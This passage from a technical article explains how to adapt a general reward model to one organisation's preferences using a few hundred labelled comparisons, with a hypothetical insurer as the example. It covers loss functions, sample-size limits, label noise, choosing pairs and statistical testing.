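# Aligning a base reward model to one organisation's preferences with a small labelled dataset

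## Reward models and what an organisation wants from one

A reward model reads a question and a candidate answer and returns a score, which is meant to be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers need these scores to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better, so developers collect many of these choices and train a reward model to predict them. They then use its scores wherever asking people each time would cost too much. Training a chatbot on the scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

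Public reward models learn from the pooled choices of many people. An organisation that offers its customers a chatbot may judge answers by standards those people never considered, and it may have only a few hundred labelled examples of them. One option is to start with a *base reward model*, which already predicts general preferences, and change or instruct it until its scores match the organisation's preferences. The result is an *adapted reward model*.

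Claims staff at a hypothetical insurer have labelled 300 *comparisons*, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. They prefer short answers that quote the policy clause and do not guess the payout. In one comparison, a customer asks how much she will get for a kitchen flooded by a burst pipe. The staff chose Answer A, which quotes the clause on escape of water and adds that a loss adjuster sets the amount, in two sentences. Answer B is four friendly paragraphs long and estimates the payout at £3,000 to £5,000.

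### From a comparison to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. Normally a final layer turns that list into a prediction of the next token. The most common reward model replaces this layer with a "linear head", which turns the list at the answer's final token into a single number. Lambert shows this in code in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. If $h$ is that list, the reward is $r = w \cdot h + b$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, usually along with the weights of the underlying language model.

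People supply choices and the head produces scores, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$ and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the scores take any value, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

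$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its argument is the *margin*, the reward of one answer minus the reward of the other. The predictions depend only on margins, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them, and a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

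Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single comparison with preferred answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$ to the prompt $x$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the base reward model gives the insurer's answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 2.0. The margin in favour of A is −0.8, so the model puts the chance that a judge prefers A at $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$, and the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$. If further training moves the scores to 1.9 and 1.5, the margin becomes +0.4, the probability 0.60 and the loss 0.51. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma)$, which is −0.69 before the change, −0.40 after it, and would be about −0.05 at a margin of 3. Comparisons that the model still gets wrong therefore have the most effect on the weights, and an easy pair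 with a wrong label has as much effect as any.

A preference label records which answer won but not by how much. Some developers have therefore collected graded ratings. For its Llama 2 language model, Meta added a term to the reward model's loss that called for a wider margin between the two answers' scores when raters had a strong preference. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

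### Scores and verdicts

A reward model with a linear head is a *scalar* reward model (many papers say "discriminative" or "classifier"). A *generative* reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output and names the better answer in text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical recipe. The prompt contains the question, both answers and an instruction to reply "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. When "A" is the correct reply, training minimises $-\log \pi(\text{A} \mid s)$, where $s$ is the whole prompt and $\pi(\text{A} \mid s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to "A". An organisation can also skip the training and ask an off-the-shelf language model, called a *judge model*, for a verdict.

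Judging which of two answers is better doesn't give a score for either one. Wang and colleagues score a single answer by having the model compare it with a reference answer twice, once in each order, and averaging its two probabilities of winning. Using both orders matters because language models tend to favour the answer in one position, regardless of its content.

The two designs have similar losses. When "A" and "B" are the only possible replies, the generative loss equals $-\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the raw scores that the model assigns to the two letters. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that each raw score depends on both answers. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, add a third family, implicit reward models, which derive a reward from the probabilities with which a language model generates an answer. They note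 that these generally predict preferences less well than explicit ones.

Whether a scalar or a generative model suits an organisation better is unsettled, and benchmark results conflict. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same public comparisons. The scalar model did better on fresh examples from the same source and the generative one on examples from elsewhere, a result they call preliminary. On *WritingPreferenceBench*, a test of literary taste that removes differences in objective quality, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 52.7% accuracy for scalar models and 81.8% for generative models that reason before they answer. Yet on the writing questions of *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a leading scalar model reached 67.69% and a generative verifier 62.40%. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), scalar models also do better on preference, but generative models do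 better on mathematical reasoning, at over 90% against around 70%. The accuracy of individual models in *Beyond Correctness* ranged from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre, so an insurer can infer very little from any of these averages about how well a model would judge its own letters to policyholders.

### What the scores are for

Organisations use reward models mainly for ranking answers, training a policy model and evaluation. The *policy model* is the language model whose answers the organisation wants to improve.

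The simplest form of ranking is *best-of-n sampling*, which changes no model weights. The policy model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the customer sees only the one with the highest score. The result therefore depends entirely on which answer ranks first. Suppose that one in five of the insurer's draft answers guesses a payout and that the base reward model always scores such a guess highest. With $n = 4$, the chance that at least one draft contains a guess is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, so the customer would see a guess about three times as often as with no reward model.

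Policy training builds the scores into the language model itself. The usual objective rewards high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A simpler variant samples many answers, keeps those with the highest reward and fine-tunes the policy model on them. Finally, evaluation uses the reward model only to compare models, such as last month's chatbot and this month's, not to train them.

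*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, makes it practical to change a network as large as a base reward model. Such a network consists mostly of large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the network computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ of size 4,096 × 8 and $A$ of size 8 × 4,096, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The 8 is the rank, which limits how many independent directions of change $BA$ can express. Removing $BA$ restores the base model exactly.

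### Whose preferences they are

For each kind of answer, an organisation's preferences are the rankings that the people with authority over it would uphold on the organisation's behalf. Under this definition, the labels are evidence of the preferences rather than the preferences themselves, and this distinction matters in hard cases.

An organisation's preferences are different from one person's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on personal taste. Each item includes a profile of one user, an answer that follows that user's personal rubric and an answer that violates it. The user is the final authority on what they like. But a claims handler who labels answers for her firm may enjoy reading chatty ones and still label the terse one as better, because she is applying the firm's preference, which will stay the same after she leaves.

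Expertise in a subject is not enough either. A reward model could judge answers about insurance law accurately and still miss what this insurer wants, since a rival selling the same cover might want its chatbot to offer a rough payout range, and both insurers' answers can be accurate. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) makes the same point about lending, where policy varies between institutions with their appetite for risk, their customers and their regulators. It describes an organisation's values as decision policies built up over time, partly in written rules and partly in professional judgement that nobody has fully put into words. Staff labels are attractive because they can capture some of that unwritten judgement.

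A base reward model aims at the public's average preference. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the standard practice of merging all feedback into one reward function for the whole population, and points out that this works less well where people disagree considerably. Even where people agree, an organisation may want something different. Most customers would probably like an estimated figure, for example, but the insurer withholds it because a written guess can lead to a dispute.

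### Staff who disagree, and staff who depart from policy

Suppose ten claims handlers split six to four on which of two answers is better. Fitting the Bradley–Terry loss to those ten labels alone gives a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, a mild preference for the majority's choice. The margin would be the same if the firm had a real but slight preference, but the two situations call for different treatment.

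Majority voting among labellers is a poor way to settle what an organisation wants, because the result depends on who happened to be labelling that week, though it is the right way to estimate what a population likes. The decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the work, which at the insurer is the head of claims. There is little published research on this point, so the answer rests on the definition and on ordinary management practice. The head of claims may find that the disagreement follows the product, with motor handlers wanting one thing and home handlers another. Both groups are then right, and the prompt should say which product is involved. She may instead rule for one side, and the labels then follow her ruling. Or she may decide that the firm does not care, in which case the pair should count as a tie or be dropped from the data, since forcing a winner teaches the reward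 model a preference that nobody holds.

Labels that contradict written policy are more awkward. Suppose the insurer's policy requires every answer about a claim to mention the customer's right to complain, but the staff prefer short answers and keep choosing ones that leave it out. Their labels may be consistent with one another, so a reward model could learn them well and score high on held-out comparisons while always favouring answers that break the rule.

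Weller and Barkett used a German dataset of past consumer credit decisions to estimate how heavily lenders relied on each fact about an applicant. Personal status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16, the same as housing, and being a foreign worker had 0.13. Anti-discrimination law now restricts the use of such attributes. A model that matched the lenders' record perfectly would have reproduced that reliance along with their sound judgements about risk. Weller and Barkett also gave five language models the historical weights as guidance. The models moved towards those weights on legitimate factors such as the state of the applicant's bank account (from 0.18 to 0.35), but not on personal status or foreign-worker status. This pattern may partly reflect difficulty with the task rather than good sense, because the models' decisions were right only 44–54% of the time on a balanced set of cases.

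Weller and Barkett name past practice, stated commitments and current regulation as candidates for the standard, and leave the choice to the organisation. The definition narrows that choice. Claims staff have authority to apply the policy but not to amend it, so whoever owns the written rule, perhaps the compliance department, should settle the dispute within the law. If the rule is right, the staff should relabel the examples. If it no longer makes sense, its owner should change it first, and then the labels can stand. Nobody should train on the labels and let the policy lapse unannounced. A preference can also be lawful, official and bad for customers, but that problem is best discussed with the other ways adapted reward models fail.

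### Where general reward models fall short

Base reward models need adapting because they do not already rank answers as organisations do. They have trouble even with the preferences they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared an open reward model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%. The trained model scored the rejected answer higher in the other 26% of pairs, including 8% of all pairs that it had ranked correctly before training. The model was small, at 435 million parameters, and many of the pairs were hard to tell apart. A language model asked to label the same pairs found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. Among the pairs where it did find a difference and the reward model was wrong both before and after training, it agreed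 with the human choice only 34% of the time. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may well be due to bad human labels.

Newer models have more specific faults, several of which are relevant to the insurer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change one property while keeping the others as constant as they could, then compared the choices of reward models and judge models with the majority vote of three people. They used 100 questions for each of five properties. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. The vague versions made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, which is nearly the opposite of quoting a clause. The vagueness questions were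 about research on language processing, so applying the result to insurance is a guess, though a plausible one.

Public reward models also differ from one another, so an organisation that picks one also picks some values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading open reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words of achievement and freedom higher, while models built on Google's Gemma ranked words of love and friendship higher, a difference of medium size (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43). The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. One-word answers are very different from claims letters, but the finding does show that preference data alone do not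 determine what a reward model rewards. Preference data also vary: according to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), people voting in public chatbot arenas do not seem to favour polite answers, whereas the raters behind other well-known datasets do.

Reward models match some groups' opinions better than others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put survey questions to seven open reward models and compared the distribution of their scores over the possible replies with the distribution of people's replies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with all respondents to PRISM, an international feedback project, ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another. On a set of American opinion polls, the ranking of demographic groups by agreement was fairly stable across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so the same groups tend to be matched less well whichever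 model one uses.

These studies concern demographic groups, and none tested a reward model against one firm's own labels. *RMGAP* comes closer because it varies the preference being tested. The best scalar model picked the right answer of two in 73.10% of ordinary chat comparisons. When the task was to pick the best of several answers, as in best-of-n sampling, the figure fell to 56.11% for chat and 45.19% for writing. Work on organisational rules has so far concerned chatbots. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, wrote policies for 30 imitation companies and posed questions that each involved several of a company's policies; nine language models mishandled 33.1% of them. The insurer's preference also combines several requirements, since an answer can be brief and quote the clause but still guess the payout. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, argue that a firm in a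 regulated industry should assess compliance rule by rule, because a single overall score does not show how a system reached it.

The insurer can check how well the base reward model already matches its preferences by having the model score both answers in each of the 300 comparisons. The model's *preference accuracy* on the insurer's data is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. It also helps to measure this separately for pairs where the preference depends on length, on quoting the clause or on guessing a payout, although each of those figures will be based on far fewer than 300 labels.

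## What a few hundred comparisons can establish

The insurer needs some of its 300 comparisons to adapt the base reward model and others to check whether the adaptation worked. It can't use the same comparison for both, because the model may have memorised a label it trained on. Keeping more comparisons for the check makes it more precise but leaves the model less to learn from.

### How quickly the error shrinks

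Suppose that training changes only the linear head and leaves the rest of the network alone. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case. The head weighs $d$ fixed features of each answer, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true weights $\theta^\star$. The weights $\hat\theta$ that make the $n$ recorded choices most probable then satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

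$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

On the left-hand side, $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the $n$ comparisons, where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' features in a comparison. With $\lambda = 0$, the left-hand side is therefore the root-mean-square error of the fitted margins. On the right, $C$ is an unspecified constant, $B$ caps the size of the weights, and $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at a large margin, where the curve is nearly flat and a label carries little information. A small positive $\lambda$ keeps the bound usable when the comparisons don't cover every direction in feature space.

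If we keep only $d$ and $n$, the error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 300 comparisons, that is 3.7 for a head with 4,096 weights and 0.16 for one with 8. Suppose the staff would prefer one answer in a pair 70% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. An error of 0.16 in the margin would put the estimate between 67% and 73%, while an error of 3.7 could put it anywhere from 5% to 99%. We can't use either figure to predict the insurer's actual error, because the constants we left out are large. If margins run up to 2, $1/\gamma$ alone is about 9.5. The ratio between the two figures is more reliable. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and a 4,096-weight head would need about 154,000 comparisons to match the error of an 8-weight head trained on 300.

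Unless some of the feature differences are redundant, a head with more weights than training comparisons can fit any set of labels. For example, a head with 4,096 weights can reproduce 300 labels chosen by tossing a coin, so perfect accuracy on the training comparisons is no evidence that the model has learned anything.

A better fitting method cannot remove the difficulty in general either. Zhu and colleagues prove that, once $n$ is large enough relative to $d$, for every method there is some problem on which the answers it picks fall short of the best by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. This is a worst-case result, and an organisation can do better if it knows something besides its labels.

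### What the base reward model contributes

The base reward model supplies that extra knowledge, since most of what the public likes, such as relevant and readable answers, also suits insurance customers. The model then has to learn only how the firm's preferences differ from the public's, and there may be only a few differences.

Statisticians call such a starting point a prior. In practice, one writes the new weights as $w_0 + \Delta$, where $w_0$ comes from the base model, and adds a penalty $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ to the loss. The correction $\Delta$ then stays near zero in any direction where the comparisons give little reason to move it. In ridge regression, the standard version of this method, the number of dimensions that matter is

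$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda},$$

where $s_j$ measures how much the compared answers differ along direction $j$. A direction with plenty of variation counts as nearly one dimension and a direction with hardly any counts as nearly none. Suppose that answers differ a lot along 8 directions ($s = 1$) and very little along the other 4,088 ($s = 0.001$). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the effective dimension is $8 \times 0.91 + 4{,}088 \times 0.0099$, or about 48, and $\sqrt{48/300}$ is 0.40. That is much worse than 0.16 but far better than 3.7. Real text may well look like this: Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie near a low-dimensional surface.

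If the firm disagrees with the public about something that rarely varies in the 300 comparisons, the prior keeps the base model's preference in place. The term $\lambda B^2$ in the bound above accounts for this error. Measuring the weights from $w_0$ instead of zero makes $B$ the distance between the public's weights and the firm's, so the term is small when the base model is already close to the firm's preferences and grows with that distance. The base model's features must also represent the relevant property. If none of them responds to a quoted policy clause, refitting the head cannot make the model reward one.

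This theory doesn't cover training the whole network or a LoRA adapter, which adjusts far more parameters than training a linear head. A short training run from the base model also stays close to it, so the same reasoning probably applies loosely. The learning curves Wang and colleagues measured for *GRAM*, covered in the next section, are better evidence on that point.

### Features that match by chance

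A small sample can also favour the wrong explanation outright. Imagine 50 labelled comparisons and a list of 1,000 yes/no features that have nothing to do with the firm's preferences, such as whether answer A uses more commas than answer B. Each irrelevant feature matches each label with probability one half. The chance that one of them matches at least 35 of the 50 labels is

$$\sum_{k=35}^{50}\binom{50}{k}2^{-50} \approx 0.0033,$$

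so about 3 of the 1,000 will do so. The expected number is the same even if the features overlap with one another. About 3 more will match at most 15 labels, and these look just as useful with the sign reversed.

Suppose staff really do prefer the response that quotes the clause 70% of the time. Quoting the clause still has only a 57% chance of matching 35 or more of the same 50 labels. A training procedure that selects features only by their fit to the labels cannot distinguish this real preference from the commas.

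With 300 labels the problem is smaller. A 70% match means 210 labels, and the chance that any of the 1,000 irrelevant features matches that many is negligible. About 3 of them will still match 174 or more, or 58%, so a weak preference remains hard to tell from a coincidence. The figures for 50 labels also apply when the insurer looks at a subset of that size, and perhaps only 50 of the 300 comparisons concern flood damage. A short list of candidate features helps most. If the insurer names five before looking at the labels, the expected number of coincidental 70% matches in 50 labels is under 0.02.

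More labels won't help if a spurious feature systematically accompanies the preferred one. If every answer that quotes the clause is also short, 3,000 such comparisons won't distinguish a preference for quoting from a preference for brevity. The firm has to find or write pairs in which the answer that quotes the clause is not the shorter one.

### Noisy labels and the ceiling on accuracy

So far, this section has assumed that labels are as good as the Bradley–Terry model implies. Real labellers also make mistakes, get tired and interpret instructions differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 73% ± 3 points agreement for its training labels. *DMoERM* (2024) says human preference labels are usually 60–75% consistent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its own authors agreed only about 60% of the time when picking the best of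 four texts, where chance would give 25%.

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can appear. If each member of the claims staff picks the answer that the head of claims would uphold with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, then two of them are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 73% then implies $q = 0.84$. A reward model that always agreed with the head of claims would therefore score only about 84% against one person's labels. If some pairs are easy and others are close to coin tosses, the same 73% agreement implies a lower ceiling, though never below 73%. A measured accuracy of 80% could therefore be close to the best possible.

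Noise in the test labels also makes improvements look smaller. If a fraction $q$ of the labels are correct, a model whose true accuracy is $a$ has a measured accuracy of $qa + (1-q)(1-a)$, so with $q = 0.84$ a real gain of 5 points shows up as 3.4.

Asking several people about each pair raises the ceiling. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right 93% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeller. If the researchers were no more accurate than the labellers and all mistakes were independent, the expected agreement for the majority would be 78%, so most of the disagreement looks like individual error rather than true ties. Changing the question can also help. In *DMoERM*, annotators who scored five separate qualities before giving an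 overall preference agreed more often than annotators who ranked the answers directly. The insurer could ask its staff whether each answer quotes the clause and whether it guesses a payout before asking which answer is better.

Noisy labels affect training less than one might expect. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of four public datasets. Up to a point, this barely changed the accuracy of the resulting reward models, but it made them less confident. For example, if people prefer an answer 90% of the time and someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the recorded preference falls to 74%. The same answer is still preferred, but the margin that a model learns drops from 2.2 to 1.0. Those datasets had many thousands of comparisons, so random flips could average out. With only 300, the result depends more on which labels happen to be wrong.

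Mistakes in preference data are also unevenly spread. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who label a pair correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the true difference in reward and $\beta$ is the quality of the annotation. At $\beta = 0$ the labels are random, and for any other $\beta$ most errors fall on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also links noise to ambiguous prompts, and estimates the share of wrong labels at 3.6% in the public dataset HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% of the labels in SHP were wrong, they would be almost worthless, so the estimate probably counts as errors many labels on which reasonable people differ.

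*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tried filtering out low-confidence labels on real data and found that this generally hurt. Those labels were less useful than confident ones but better than nothing. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons led to worse choices in a simulation with a small network, and suggests that filtering out ambiguous ones may be necessary. The real-data result is the better guide for an organisation with 300 labels, so keeping doubtful labels is better than discarding them, and asking the head of claims about a doubtful pair is better than either. Noise also matters for later use of the scores, since it contributed most to overoptimisation in the simulations of *AlpacaFarm* (2023).

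### Which pairs to label

If staff time limits the firm to 300 labels, it can at least choose the pairs well. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds from below the share of pairs that a fitted reward model puts in the right order. In simplified form, for any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(|\text{true margin}| \ge k) \;-\; \frac{c \cdot \text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}.$$

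The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of comparisons increases. The connectivity $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is high when the comparisons link all kinds of answers and low when some kinds are barely linked to the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that it can take a large estimation error to flip the order of a pair with a large margin, and that better connectivity makes the error smaller.

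Poor coverage is especially harmful when the firm uses only the top-ranked answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which always picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the number of comparisons $n$. A pessimistic rule, which lowers the scores of answers that the comparisons cover poorly, has a loss that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

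Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, turn these ideas into a rule for choosing pairs. Their paper appeared at the ICML conference under the title *Active Reward Modeling*. The rule looks for the batch $\mathcal{C}$ of pairs that maximises the determinant

$$\left|\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top\right|,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the current model's probability that the first answer in pair $i$ wins. The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so lopsided pairs count for little. The determinant favours variety. Suppose that the insurer can label two evenly matched pairs and tracks two features, length and guessing a payout. If both pairs differ only in length, the determinant is zero, because the labels reveal nothing about payouts. With one pair of each kind it is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$.

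Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two public datasets, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to represent the answers. In each round, the rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, a stronger reward model labelled them, and a small network trained on all the pairs labelled so far. Over five repetitions, the determinant rule and a variant that takes account of earlier labels ranked answers more accurately than the other rules and varied less from run to run. Picking only the pairs closest to 50% was less stable. The paper shows the advantage as gaps between learning curves and doesn't give a percentage of labels saved. Smaller batches with frequent retraining worked better, which is encouraging for a firm that labels a few dozen pairs a week. But just one of the larger batches would use up the insurer's whole labelling budget.

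Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, raise a theoretical objection to the rule, which is that classical designs of this kind aim to reduce uncertainty wherever it lies. If a pair's margin is somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5, the winner is clear even though the estimate is vague. A margin between −0.3 and 0.5 is estimated much more tightly, but either response could still be the winner. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair, and they report needing fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

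Other experiments cast doubt on whether choosing pairs this way beats random choice by much. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on data from several selection rules and tested them on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Their starting model scored 0.290. Training on random pairs added 0.278 and training on the most uncertain pairs added 0.297, a difference within the 0.02 that they treat as noise. A rule favouring pairs that may differ widely in quality added 0.339. They argue that clear gaps give cleaner labels, which is nearly the opposite of the advice to label close calls. But a language model supplied their labels, and the datasets contained tens of thousands of comparisons.

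*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an uncertainty-based selection rule gave no significant gain over random choice, although it took about 20 times as long to run. The paper trained policy models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and tested only one such rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced human labels on control tasks, such as steering through a maze, and no active method beat its random counterpart.

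The insurer should probably draw prompts at random from real enquiries, with a quota for each product, and add a few pairs that separate features such as brevity and quoting. This gives most of the variety that the determinant rule would give, without relying on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be poor after a few dozen labels. The firm can also use the randomly drawn pairs to estimate how often the adapted model will be right. It can't do this with pairs that an algorithm picked for being informative, because they don't represent ordinary enquiries.

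### How much a test can show

Suppose that the adapted reward model ranks 70 of 100 test comparisons correctly. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} = 0.70 \pm 0.09,$$

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. On a small test this formula can fail badly. If a model gets all 20 payout comparisons right, it gives an interval of exactly 100%, which is absurd. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, implements in a free software library, runs from 84% to 100% for the 20 payout pairs and from 60% to 78% for the 70 out of 100.

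These intervals assume that the comparisons are independent. If staff compare several answers to the same customer's question, the results tend to be right or wrong together. With four comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 100 comparisons carry as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to 12 points either way. Resampling whole prompts when computing the interval accounts for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argued for this kind of correction, but practice has been slow to change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

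The insurer mostly wants to know whether adaptation helped, and it can answer that more precisely by running both models on the same comparisons. Suppose that, on 200 test comparisons, the base and adapted models are both right or both wrong on 170. Those pairs don't help to choose between the models. On the other 30, the adapted model is right 20 times and the base model 10 times, so accuracy has risen by 10/200, or 5 points. If the two models were equally good, each of the 30 would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 is

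$$p = 2\sum_{k=20}^{30}\binom{30}{k}2^{-30} \approx 0.10.$$

A result this strong would turn up about one time in ten if there were no real difference, so it does not meet the customary 0.05 threshold. If one more of the 30 had gone to the adapted model, $p$ would have been 0.04, which is a good reason not to treat 0.05 as a sharp cutoff. This calculation is McNemar's test. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would have given a $p$ of about 0.26 for a rise from 70% to 75%, because variation in question difficulty, which affects both models, would then count as noise.

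Small tests miss most modest gains, so a non-significant result doesn't mean that adaptation failed. If two models differ on 15% of comparisons and the adapted one is truly 5 points better, the firm would need about 470 test comparisons for an 80% chance of a significant result, more than it has in total. For a true gain of 10 points, with the models differing on 20% of comparisons, about 155 would be enough.

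Trying many variants makes the results of a small test even less reliable. If ten adapted models were all truly 70% accurate and their errors on 100 test comparisons were independent, the best of the ten would score about 77% on average, by luck alone. Multiple comparisons are a problem even for large tests. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine language models on an exam of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairings, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

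### Dividing 300 labels

No formula gives the best split, but the two square-root rules show the trade-off in each split. The table assumes a method with 8 effective dimensions and a test accuracy of 70%.

| Training labels | Test labels | Training error, √(8/n) | 95% interval on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 0.18 | ±12.7 points |
| 200 | 100 | 0.20 | ±9.0 points |
| 150 | 150 | 0.23 | ±7.3 points |
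| 100 | 200 | 0.28 | ±6.4 points |

Moving 100 labels from a training set of 250 to the test set raises the training error by 29% and narrows the test interval by 42%. An even split is therefore a reasonable default, and it leaves roughly enough test labels to detect a 10-point gain. A firm that only wants to write its preferences into a judge model's instructions needs fewer training labels and can test on more. An extra 100 training labels would hardly help a method with thousands of effective dimensions.

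The firm should use only the training half to choose between methods, penalties and training lengths. It can do this by cross-validation, dividing the 150 comparisons into five groups of 30, training on four groups, checking on the fifth, and rotating until every group has served as the check. It should not use the 150 test comparisons until one candidate is left. All comparisons that share a prompt should go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the test would include prompts the model had already seen in training. After the test, the firm may retrain the winning method on all 300 labels. The final model will probably be slightly better than the one it tested, though the firm will not have measured the final model's performance.

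Synthetic comparisons may have a place in training, but the test labels must come from people who speak for the organisation. A test with a judge model's labels measures agreement with the judge. If the judge agrees with the claims staff on 80% of pairs, and the adapted model, trained on the judge's labels, agrees with the judge on 95%, the test would report 95%, but the model would agree with the staff on only 75% to 85%. When Oh and colleagues used a small reward model as both labeller and evaluator, their policy models often won more than 90% of comparisons against the starting model, even though accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points in some cases.

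Human labels can mislead in a similar way if the same people label both the training and the test pairs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that such a test shows only that the model has fitted those labellers, including any quirks in how they work. At the insurer, the head of claims, or experienced staff who labelled none of the training pairs, should label the test pairs without seeing either model's scores.

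## Further training of the base reward model

The insurer has about 150 comparisons to train on. The most direct way to use them is to continue training the base reward model, with the insurer's comparisons in place of the public's. The loss is still $-\log\sigma$ of the margin, and only the starting point and the data are different.

### Which weights change, and by how much

Suppose the base reward model has 8 billion weights. The firm could train just the reward head, which has 4,096 weights. This changes how much each existing feature counts but can't produce new ones. LoRA at rank 8 on 128 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096, trains about 8.4 million weights inside the network, so it can change the features too. Full training changes all 8 billion weights.

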